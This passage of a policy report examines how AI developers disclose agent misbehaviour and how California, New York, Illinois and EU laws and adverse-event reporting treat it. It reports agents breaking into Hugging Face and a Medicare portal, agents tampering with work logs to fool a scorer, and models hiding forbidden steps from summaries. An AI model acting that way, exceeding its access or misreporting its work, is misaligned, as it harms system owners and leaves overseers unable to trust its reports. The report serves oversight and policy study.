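One part of the Hugging Face case closely resembles finding B. The agents expected a scoring program to read the record of their work and reject answers they had obtained by cheating. METR found that at least 20 percent of the agents it studied showed a clear interest in tampering with this record. About 7 percent of the records contained some false entries, though all the false entries METR found were small trials.

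OpenAI, however, says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two organisations may have been describing different runs or different kinds of log. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking OpenAI's claims was outside its remit.

If agents can alter the record, the developer needs a log that the agents cannot reach, which is a security fix. It would let staff see the attempts but would not make the agents less inclined to deceive. According to METR, the agents' reasoning concerned the automated scorer, not human reviewers. OpenAI likewise saw little evidence of attempts to thwart people. A log that agents cannot alter would be useful to both people and programs, whichever the agents were trying to fool.

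### The Medicare portal

At least one investigation besides the Hugging Face one found OpenAI agents in other people's systems. Early on 19 June in Australia (18 June UTC), an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance programme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

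OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of past test and training runs. OpenAI did not email Services Australia, which runs Medicare, until 10 September. The email described a "security vulnerability" and went to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff first saw it almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator did not hear about it until nine days after the email.

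This inbox would have suited an ordinary vulnerability report, but OpenAI's email also reported an intrusion, because an agent run by OpenAI had already used the flaw to break in. Responding to an intrusion requires people who can preserve logs and find out what the intruder took. OpenAI explained in the email that its model had used the flaw, and it offered evidence and a briefing, but Services Australia handled the email as part of the inbox's daily routine.

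Australia made the breach public on 24 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay and said investigators would also ask why government systems had not detected the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, and that its models had taken unintended actions on several government websites and services.

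Services Australia worked on repairing the flaw and strengthening the portal. These repairs protect the server but don't change the agent's tendency to respond to a refusal by trying to break in elsewhere, which only OpenAI could change. The government also set up a taskforce and a rapid review by several agencies, and the case strengthened its argument for an AI safety law in 2027.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

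On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's first statement about Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests, which dated back to April, were misconfigured. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model. Malicious software that Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 systems.

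The misconfiguration was an ordinary defect, and such a defect explains more here than in the Medicare case. If a model is told to attack a target in a test and is connected to a real company by mistake, it may be following its instructions. It would be misaligned if it recognised that the company was outside the test and continued anyway. To tell which happened, an investigator has to know the model's instructions and what evidence it had that the target was real.

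Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused some higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Halting the evaluations prevented the same mistake from exposing anyone else. Pausing the training could give Anthropic time to change what the models were learning, but would not correct a model by itself.

### The release that OpenAI cancelled

GPT-6.1 Astra is the only one of the 2026 cases in which the developer acted on test results before release. OpenAI had planned to release the model to the public in October. It shelved the release after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do, Reuters reported on 28 September, citing The Wall Street Journal.

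The reported problem was the model's disposition. Better isolation would have protected OpenAI's own tests, but customers would have used the model in their own systems, with whatever access they chose to give it. Withholding the model protected customers from the tendency but did not correct it. In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI released the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts.

### From discovery to disclosure

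The table gives the main dates. A dash marks a step that did not apply or whose date is uncertain.

| Behaviour | Discovery | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flatters users and encourages rash acts, from 24 April 2025 | By 27 April | With the public disclosure | Week of 28 April; fuller account on 2 May | New system prompt on 27 April; old version restored from 28 April |
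| Models of both companies show sycophancy and other faults in joint tests, 2025 | Early summer | — | 27 August | Changes in later models |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, 11–13 July 2026 | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI on 19–20 July | 20 July | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI on 21 July | Test stopped from 19 July; research model shut down by 25 July |
| OpenAI agent opens non-public files on Medicare portal, 18 June 2026 (UTC) | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | Portal strengthened; government review |
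| Anthropic models enter three organisations' systems, from April 2026 | By 30 July | — | 30 July | Some tests halted and some training paused |
| GPT-6.1 Astra exceeds its authorised scope in tests, 2026 | By 28 September | — | 28 September, in the press | Public release shelved |

OpenAI notified Hugging Face within about a day of the alert that led it to discover the connection. Hugging Face had already detected the attack, published an account of it and replaced some of its stolen credentials, so the two companies could match their evidence. Services Australia had noticed nothing, so it depended entirely on OpenAI to report the incident. OpenAI did so at least 29 days after recording it.

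An embargo would have served little purpose in either case while the victim did not know what had happened. The owner of a breached system needs to know immediately, even if the developer cannot yet explain the model's behaviour. The public can be told after the owner has fixed the vulnerability. The developer could publish its account of the model's disposition even later, provided it has already stopped or restricted the model.

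### How often, and why

Self-reported cases cannot show how often models misbehave. OpenAI searched billions of runs in the review that found the Medicare breach, but calculating a rate would also require knowing how many similar actions it found and estimating how many it missed. OpenAI says hindsight helped it improve its searches after the Hugging Face case, so the number of disclosures in the following months partly reflects how hard developers were looking.

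The cases that become public are also unrepresentative. A break-in at another company has a victim who may notice it. A model that omits a forbidden step from a summary, as in finding B, might go undetected, and a developer that did notice would face less pressure to disclose it. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

Even detailed figures for one incident can be misleading, because the rate of misbehaviour depends on which agents are counted. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the ExploitGym runs, so the 1,200 on the message board were at most about 6 percent of them. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined in. Neither figure shows how a model would behave in an ordinary office task that it can complete, with the usual safeguards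 in place.

Motive is even harder to establish, and accounts of it in the Hugging Face case differ. In late July, Fortune (2026) described the agents as looking for answers to the test and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI's August report also presents the break-in mainly as a search for solutions. But METR concluded that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. They already had a way to produce the correct answers but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them.

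These explanations require different fixes. If the agents were trying to get the answers, OpenAI could protect the answers better and remove the impossible tasks. If they were trying to deceive the scorer, OpenAI would also have to look for training that rewarded deceiving graders, and test whether the agents did the same in other kinds of work.

METR's account has limits, most of which METR describes in detail. Its team spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI chose the period under investigation, agreed seven questions with METR and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes it. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

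The team had about 1,300 records to examine, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. That model had taken part in the attack. METR did not catch it lying, but found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive.

METR wants developers to log such incidents systematically and have the motives behind the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. A log could be used to estimate how often such incidents occur if developers recorded how many runs they had searched and what they had searched for. To explain the motives, investigators would also need access to the training that produced the behaviour, which was outside the scope of METR's work at OpenAI.

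## What reporting laws require

OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell the Australian government about the Medicare break-in, and no reporting law set that timetable. California and the European Union now require developers of the most powerful models to report certain incidents by set deadlines, and New York and Illinois will do so from January 2027. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU had adopted an incident reporting law for general-purpose AI by July 2025.

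### What counts as an incident in California

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It grew out of a report by experts whom Governor Gavin Newsom convened after vetoing a stricter bill, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. The experts recommended "adverse event reporting", a term from medicine, as Loring notes in *California AI policy report outlines proposed comprehensive regulatory framework*. The legislature followed that model more than the one used in software security, and the word "vulnerability" does not appear in the law's reporting section.

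*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Most of the law depends on the term "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

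A developer has to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, under conditions that the law sets out.

The developer must report the incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report must give the incident's date, a short description of it, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model.

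Unlike a software vendor, the developer gets no time to prepare a fix before telling anyone outside, and its report does not have to propose one. The office may pass reports to other parts of government, but it has no duty to warn people who could reduce the harm. The reporting section does not require the developer to tell the victim of a break-in.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must separately send the office a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of their models. When they release a model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results.

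### The clause on deception

Deception is the only incident on California's list that does not require harm, and its clause comes close to describing finding B. It applies when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert" the developer's controls or monitoring. The behaviour must occur "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

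Deleting a log entry plausibly subverts monitoring, because the developer reads the log. The clause is harder to apply to a summary that leaves out a forbidden step. It covers only deception of the developer, and if the summary goes to a customer, the model has deceived the user.

Whether the exclusion for evaluations applies depends on why the team set the office tasks. If the team wanted to see whether the model would hide forbidden steps, the developer has no incident to report. If it was measuring how well the model does office work and found the concealment by accident, the exclusion does not seem to apply, even though this was also an evaluation. Testers often have both aims, and SB 53 does not define "evaluation".

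Finding B would probably fail the last condition anyway, because hiding a step in a few percent of office tasks is far less serious than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. To meet the condition, someone would have to argue that a model that hides small steps may also hide dangerous ones, and the developer has little reason to make that argument against itself.

The exclusion has a sensible purpose. Developers deliberately test for deception, and they might test less if they had to report every positive result to the state. But the exclusion also means that developers don't have to report deception as an incident when they find it in the tests best suited to finding it.

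The break-in at Hugging Face is a stronger candidate for a reportable incident than finding B. Some of OpenAI's agents tried to alter the record of their work during a test of hacking ability. The test was not designed to elicit tampering, so the exclusion may not apply. OpenAI could answer that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its monitors read. If the incident qualified and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, the report was due by 4 August. Outsiders cannot use a public-records request to find out whether OpenAI filed one, because SB 53 exempts these reports.

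### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act started with a broader definition of incidents. The 2025 bill included those that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", according to Willkie (2025), and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul had complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature, and signed those amendments in March 2026.

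The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident, including its exclusion for evaluations. It also cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline. Legislators got this shortened to 72 hours, which will start when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The "reasonable belief" wording is useful for misaligned behaviour, because a developer may have worrying logs long before it understands them. One of OpenAI's teams saw an agent using the improvised message board about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

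A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will receive the state's reports and the summaries of risk from internal use. The office can write rules and consider further reporting requirements, so it could try to require reports of evaluation findings without a new law.

Illinois's SB 315 also uses California's definition, and the governor has signed it, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to report an incident to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred. New York and Illinois both keep the 24-hour deadline for imminent danger.

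Of the three states, only Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. The auditor checks compliance with the section on safety frameworks, release reports and internal-use summaries, and may see unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. An auditor might notice that a developer had left out finding A. A draft of SB 53 required annual audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the enacted law does not.

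Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois, New York and California laws a de facto national standard because developers of the most advanced models will operate in all three states. In practice, a developer that meets New York's 72-hour deadline will also meet California's.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that it will. Officials therefore learn that a powerful model exists or is coming, but the notification requirement does not depend on what testers have found.

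Article 55(1)(c) separately requires the developer to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* quotes the definition of a serious incident. It covers an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these results:

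- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The definition has no equivalent of the American clause on deception. If a model deceives its developer but causes none of these results, the developer has no serious incident to report.

The Act does not specify how many days "undue delay" allows, but the EU's Code of Practice sets deadlines for developers who voluntarily sign it to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Their reports must cover the chain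 of events, the root cause and any corrective action, which should tell officials much more about why a model misbehaved than the short statement California requires.

The Code also commits signatories to give the AI Office a report on the systemic risks of each new model around the time of its release, and Finding A would belong in that report.

### Findings A and B under each law

The table covers cases in which a large developer knows about the finding, the model is above the computing threshold, and nobody has been harmed yet. The EU row applies to developers that have signed the Code.

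| Law | Finding A: the model can find and exploit software flaws | Finding B: the model sometimes hides forbidden steps |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Not an incident. May appear in the summary to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, and in the public report at release | Probably not an incident. If it is one, report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Not an incident. May appear in the summary to the office in the Department of Financial Services every three months, and in the public report at release | Probably not an incident. If it is one, report to the same office within 72 hours |
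| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Not an incident. May appear in the summary to the emergency management agency every three months, and in the public report at release | Probably not an incident. If it is one, report to the agency and the attorney general within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Not a serious incident. Belongs in the risk report to the AI Office around the time of release | Not a serious incident. May appear in the same risk report |

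These laws cover incidents better than evaluation findings. If testers learned that a model could design a pandemic virus, none of the laws would require an incident report until something further happened. The California legislature's findings in SB 53 present incident reporting as a way for the government to respond when "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public, but the law's definition of an incident leaves capabilities out.

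### How evaluation findings reach officials

Finding A would mostly reach state officials through the summaries and release reports, and the developer has a lot of control over what they contain. The quarterly summaries cover risk from internal use, such as a model attacking other companies' systems from inside the developer's network, but they need not cover what customers might do with the model. If an outside team reports a risk and the developer has not assessed it, the developer may have nothing to summarise.

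The definition of catastrophic risk also covers hacking more narrowly than biology. Expert-level help with a biological weapon counts even if a person directs every step, but hacking counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The model in finding A works without help, so it could qualify if an attack might cause enough damage. A model that helped skilled criminals work ten times faster might not qualify.

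Timing is another problem, because a finding made just after one summary could wait three months for the next. Open models may catch up in hacking ability within months, so the wait could use up much of the time defenders have to prepare.

The release report can arrive sooner, since the developer must publish it by the day it deploys the model. But it contains only summaries, and the developer may redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. The developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that knew of finding A could break the law by publicly denying that its model had the ability.

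Illinois also protects employees responsible for managing these risks if they tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, even when no incident has occurred. California forbids retaliation too and lets such employees sue over it, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). These protections would not normally help an outside team like the one behind finding A. Members of the public can use the states' reporting forms, but the forms are for critical safety incidents, and officials can decide whether to review public reports.

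### The first year of reporting

There is little public evidence yet of how well the state laws work. Only California's was in force in 2026. From January 2027, California's emergency office must produce annual reports that anonymise and combine the details of incidents. New York's reports are due from January 2028, and Illinois's first is due by January 2029.

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify*, a long study of SB 53 by Singer, Bateman and colleagues. It describes the law as a way of gathering evidence for later policy. The law relies on companies to manage risks and disclose what they know, and gives officials some power to check. The study considers important parts of this system unfinished, including how the state should sort the incident information it receives. It also argues that California will need to ensure that the government gets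 enough information about serious incidents. One of the study's writers has since joined the state office that receives the reports, and another has joined Anthropic.

John Bailey is more positive about the basic approach in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calling mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* likewise expects disclosure and incident reports to give lawmakers the information they need to improve the rules. Both institutions favor free markets and might have been expected to oppose a new mandate. But their argument depends on what the reports contain. Under the current definitions, lawmakers will learn about incidents from mandatory reports, but about most capabilities from developers' own summaries.

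There is some evidence of underreporting in Europe. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI, says that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. OpenAI also has not said whether it told the AI Office about the Medicare break-in. The institute thinks uncertainty about the scope of Article 55 may partly explain this. It wants officials to interpret the reporting duty according to its purpose and to give developers stronger incentives to report voluntarily.

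### Objections to mandatory reporting

Developers worry that a report will be used against them in court. To reassure them, the Commission states in its reporting template that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal notes. In New York, a developer can still argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, see this provision as softening the threat of liability. The state laws also exempt reports from public-records requests, and New York and Illinois do not let private individuals sue over violations of the acts themselves.

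These measures help, but both states leave people's rights under other laws intact, so a victim could still sue for negligence. The penalties for not reporting are also small. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum to count as large, a $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of that revenue. A developer that expected an expensive lawsuit might prefer to risk the fine. A larger penalty, or a rule preventing courts from using the report as evidence, would give it more reason to report.

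Companies also complain that they cannot tell what to report. Many terms in the EU's definition of a serious incident are vague or undefined, according to DLA Piper (2025). The Commission's draft guidance explains some of them, but only for high-risk AI systems, which have a separate reporting duty (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked 30*). The phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk" in the American laws is similarly unclear. Regulators could clarify these terms by publishing worked examples, and finding B would make a good one.

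The agencies may also be unable to use the reports they receive. An emergency management office handles floods and fires, and may have nobody who can judge whether a model deceived its developer. New York and Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of running their schemes, which should pay for some specialists. SB 53's reporting section has no such charge. The high thresholds should keep incident reports rare, so a small team may be able to read them all. It would also help to share the reports with CAISI, which already tests these models in the voluntary federal reviews. California and Illinois explicitly allow, but do not require, their officials to send incident reports to the federal government.

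## Adverse-event reporting as an alternative

The experts whose report led to California's law recommended adverse-event reporting, a practice that comes from medicine. Drug regulators have long dealt with products that nobody can patch. If a medicine damages the liver of one patient in 20,000, its maker cannot fix it with an update. The regulator can only learn about the harm and restrict who takes the medicine or withdraw it. With finding B, a developer is in much the same position as the drug's maker, because nobody knows why the model hides forbidden steps.

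### Suspected drug reactions and near misses in the air

Suppose a patient's liver fails three weeks after he starts a new medicine. His doctor cannot tell whether the medicine, a virus or alcohol caused it. In the United States, she can report the case to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) anyway, and so can the patient. Manufacturers must by law report the cases they learn of.

The FDA pools these reports in a database called FAERS, which outside researchers can also search. FDA staff look for signals, meaning pairs of a drug and a harm that are reported together more often than expected. If further investigation supports a signal, the agency can add a warning to the label, restrict the drug's use, require a study or seek the drug's withdrawal. It can take any of these steps without knowing how the drug causes the harm.

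Aviation also collects reports of events in which nobody was hurt. A pilot who crosses a runway without permission and narrowly avoids another aircraft can report it to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system for the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and removes names from the reports. A pilot who reports within ten days can usually avoid a fine or licence suspension. This immunity covers only unintentional violations and excludes accidents and crimes.

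*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence et al., 2025), a Stanford paper proposing adverse-event reporting for AI, credits confidential reporting with significantly improving aviation's safety culture. But reports have to lead to action, and *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) notes that incident reporting in healthcare works best when it is connected to standard corrective measures.

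### The proportional reporting ratio

One simple test for a signal is the proportional reporting ratio. It compares the share of a product's reports that concern a particular harm with the corresponding share for other products.

Suppose a regulator receives 200 reports about an AI model called X, and 20 of them concern destructive actions, such as deleting a customer's files. Of 1,500 reports about other models, 30 concern destructive actions. The ratio is:

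(20 / 200) / (30 / 1,500) = 0.10 / 0.02 = 5

If X's share had matched that of the other models, only 4 of its reports would have concerned destructive actions.

In 2001 Evans, Waller and Davis proposed treating a result as a signal if there are at least three reports, the ratio is at least 2, and a standard statistical test suggests that chance is unlikely to explain it. Model X easily meets all three conditions. When Evans, Waller and Davis applied the method to British reports on 15 new drugs, they found 481 signals. About 70 percent were known side effects, and 13 percent probably came from the patients' illnesses. The remaining 17 percent needed further investigation.

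The reports do not show how many tasks each model performed, so a ratio of 5 does not mean that X is five times as likely to destroy something. Accounting for the number of tasks can reverse the comparison, as in this invented example.

| | Model X | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of destructive actions | 20 | 30 |
| All reports | 200 | 1,500 |
| Share of reports that concern destructive actions | 10% | 2% |
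| Tasks performed | 10 million | 3 million |
| Reports of destructive actions per million tasks | 2 | 10 |

Here X has a high ratio because its users report few problems of other kinds. Per task, they report destructive actions a fifth as often as users of the other models do. The last row still covers only reported destructive actions, since users may miss some and not report others.

Unrelated complaints can also hide a signal. Suppose X starts flattering its users and 800 of them complain. Destructive actions now account for 20 of its 1,000 reports, so their share falls to 2 percent and the ratio to 1, although X deletes as many files as before. Publicity can instead inflate the ratio. If a story about X wiping a company's database spreads, X's users may report similar incidents that users of other models would leave unreported.

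The ratio also doesn't establish a cause. X's customers may mostly use it for programming and let it delete files, while the other models mainly answer questions. An investigator could limit the comparison to other models used for programming, but would also have to check whether users had given ambiguous instructions or the software around the model was at fault.

### What drug and device reports miss

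Most drug reactions go unreported. A 2006 review by Hazell and Shakir of 37 studies from 12 countries found a median under-reporting rate of 94 percent. For particular serious reactions, the median was 85 percent. Doctors have little time to report reactions, and they may not suspect the drug.

The US experience with power morcellators shows how long harm can go unreported. These surgical devices cut tissue into pieces for removal through a small incision. If a patient has an undetected cancer, the device can spread it through her abdomen. The FDA cleared the first power morcellator for sale in 1991. According to the US Government Accountability Office, the agency knew from the start that the devices could spread cancer, but received no report of this happening until December 2013. The following year it warned against using them on most women with fibroids, which are benign growths in the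 womb. Hospitals and manufacturers were already legally required to report serious harm from devices, but this did not ensure that anyone recognised and reported it.

These systems have also caught harms that trials missed. Gailmard and colleagues describe RADAR, a partnership of academic researchers and regulators set up in 1998. Adverse-event reports gave its researchers leads, but they had to investigate each one. They identified serious reactions to cancer treatments and blood thinners, sometimes sooner than the FDA did alone, and their work led to changes in drug labels and clinical guidelines.

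### Proposals for AI

Gailmard and colleagues want to combine mandatory and voluntary reporting. Developers would at first have to report only a narrow set of severe events, such as safety-critical failures, security breaches and "emergent malicious behavior". Users and companies that build on the models could voluntarily report lesser harms. Gailmard and colleagues fear that broader mandatory reporting would overwhelm the agencies with poor reports. They would also protect a company from punishment if it reported promptly and openly, unless it had been wilfully negligent or committed misconduct.

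The proposal would route reports through existing agencies where possible. A failure in an AI medical device would go to the FDA, and a failure in an aircraft's AI system would go to the aviation reporting system. It is less clear who would receive a report that an AI office assistant had deleted its log entries, though the proposal suggests that a central AI office could coordinate the agencies.

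Under the proposed scheme, an event triggers the duty to report, so the developer has less discretion than it does over a periodic summary of its own risks. The state laws leave most capability findings to such summaries. The scheme would address this weakness, but only after an event has happened.

The Federation of American Scientists has published a proposal for an entirely voluntary national hub for reporting AI adverse events, probably run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The hub would accept reports of hazards as well as events, and it is modeled partly on the FAA's and FDA's reporting systems. A voluntary hub would be easier to set up, but experience with drug reporting suggests that it would miss most events.

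Whoever collects the reports will need to record them consistently. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025), the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, offers a template for governments with different laws. The template's 29 criteria are meant to help policymakers identify high-risk systems and understand how AI affects people. If every country recorded the model and the kind of harm in the same way, a regulator could pool reports and look for signals that no single country had enough cases to detect.

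But databases still differ in what they count. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out that the OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection, also accepts near harm. They also ask whether repeated failures of one model should count as one incident or many. This matters for a signal test because if a faulty update makes X delete the files of 20 customers on one afternoon, a regulator could record 20 reports of destructive actions or only one.

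### Collecting incidents from public posts

Most AI incident databases rely heavily on news stories, which seldom cover a programming assistant that ignored an instruction. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searched posts on X for such cases in *Scheming in the wild* (2026). They looked for models that covertly pursued goals their users did not share, or showed related behaviour.

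The researchers collected 3.39 million posts from October 2025 to March 2026 that mentioned AI and included an image or a link to a shared conversation. One language model discarded clearly irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420. Another, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the evidence in each remaining post from 0 to 9. The researchers kept posts that scored at least 5 and merged duplicates, which left 698 incidents.

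The strongest case scored 8. After a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used programming library, rejected code from an AI agent, the agent wrote and published a blog post attacking him. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which had not explicitly told it to do this. Most of the evidence was weaker, and 516 of the 698 incidents scored only 5.

The researchers checked the scoring on 52 posts. Claude's scores agreed with the consensus of two human experts slightly more closely than the experts agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). This supports the scoring, but a convincing fake screenshot could fool both people and software. The researchers told Claude to mark down jokes, promotions and likely mistakes. They compare the result to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, in which patients can report their own reactions to medicines, because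 the collection is useful even though no single report is fully reliable.

Incidents rose by a factor of 4.9, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Over the same period, posts that passed the initial screening grew by a factor of 1.7, and negative posts about AI in general by 1.3. More talk about the subject therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole rise. But neither comparison shows how many more tasks people were giving to AI agents, or how much more freedom the agents had. If both grew fast enough, incidents could have increased without any model becoming worse.

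The centre now runs a Loss of Control Observatory with funding from the UK AI Security Institute. Arab48's *تزايد حوادث فقدان السيطرة على أنظمة الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reports that the observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July, nearly twice the June figure. In one case from August, an agent removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class to make room for its user. In others, agents imitated their users' writing to give themselves permission to act. Most incidents caused little harm, but the share in the more serious categories had grown.

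Eastern Eye (2026) puts the year's total at more than 1,600, with most of the posts coming from software developers. By comparison, Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July. The two collections use different definitions, but the gap suggests that news coverage misses many minor cases of misaligned behaviour.

The OECD's AI incident monitor has an entry about the Observatory's July figures, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). The entry, whose summary was written by software, covers more than 300 events, so counting the monitor's entries would give a very different total from using the Observatory's data. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) proposes another database that requires contributors to record how an AI agent failed. Older databases make such details optional or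 have no explicit place for them, so investigators have trouble telling whether two file deletions have the same cause.

### Counts without a denominator

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains why collections of incident reports cannot measure risk. The number of reports can rise because a system causes harm more often, because people use it more, or because they become more likely to notice and report the harm.

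Self-driving cars are an unusual case in which researchers can check public reports against better data. California requires companies that test the cars to report collisions and miles driven. Abraham and colleagues compared these records with 75 media-reported incidents in the AI Incident Database. Those incidents appeared in the database an average of 170 days late, and more than half of the months in the study had none. The researchers tried correcting the data for delays, mileage and publicity, but concluded that statistical models alone were inadequate.

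They propose that panels of experts use the data to place each kind of incident in one of six phases, as health agencies did during the COVID-19 pandemic. The phases run from no known cases, through rapid growth, to rare cases under effective control, and each would call for different measures. The Observatory's figures look like rapid growth, but a panel could place the incidents in that phase only if it believed they were rising faster than use. To judge this, it would need usage figures from the developers, or at least a good estimate.

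### How the approach fits findings A and B

One important advantage of adverse-event reporting for finding B is that a customer can report that a model deleted something it was told to keep, without knowing why the model did it or whether anyone can correct it. The regulator can respond with a warning or a restriction even if retraining fails.

Wide use can also reveal behaviour that tests are likely to miss. In the earlier example of a model that conceals a step in 1 of 10,000 tasks, customers would encounter about 100 concealed steps a day. If they noticed 5 percent of these and reported 6 percent of those, the regulator would still receive about nine reports a month.

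The 5 percent is the weak point in this calculation. Concealment makes a harm harder to notice, and a customer who trusts an incomplete summary won't know there is anything to report. The public collections have the same bias, since they contain cases in which a model was caught. Automated checks could help, but they also miss incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the incidents. Finding B probably needs both automated checks and customer reports, with the developer comparing logs against summaries and customers reporting discrepancies the developer missed.

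Finding A fits adverse-event reporting badly because the testers have no adverse event to report. They learned what the model can do before anyone had used it to cause harm. If a criminal later uses the model to break into a hospital's network, the hospital will see an intrusion but probably won't know that a model was involved, let alone which one. The criminal won't file a report. Only the developer might connect the attack to the model, and it can't if the criminal runs a downloaded copy.

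For the worst capabilities, waiting for adverse events is unacceptable even if the reporting works perfectly. Requiring three reports before a signal counts is sensible for skin rashes but not for engineered pandemics. Four additions to the system could make up for some of these weaknesses.

### Near misses

Near-miss reports would let a regulator learn from failed attempts. For finding B, the reports could cover forbidden actions that a permission check blocked or false log entries that a monitor caught. For finding A, a developer could report that it had banned an account for trying to use the model in a real attack. The regulator would then have evidence of misuse before anyone was harmed, though only after the testers had made their discovery.

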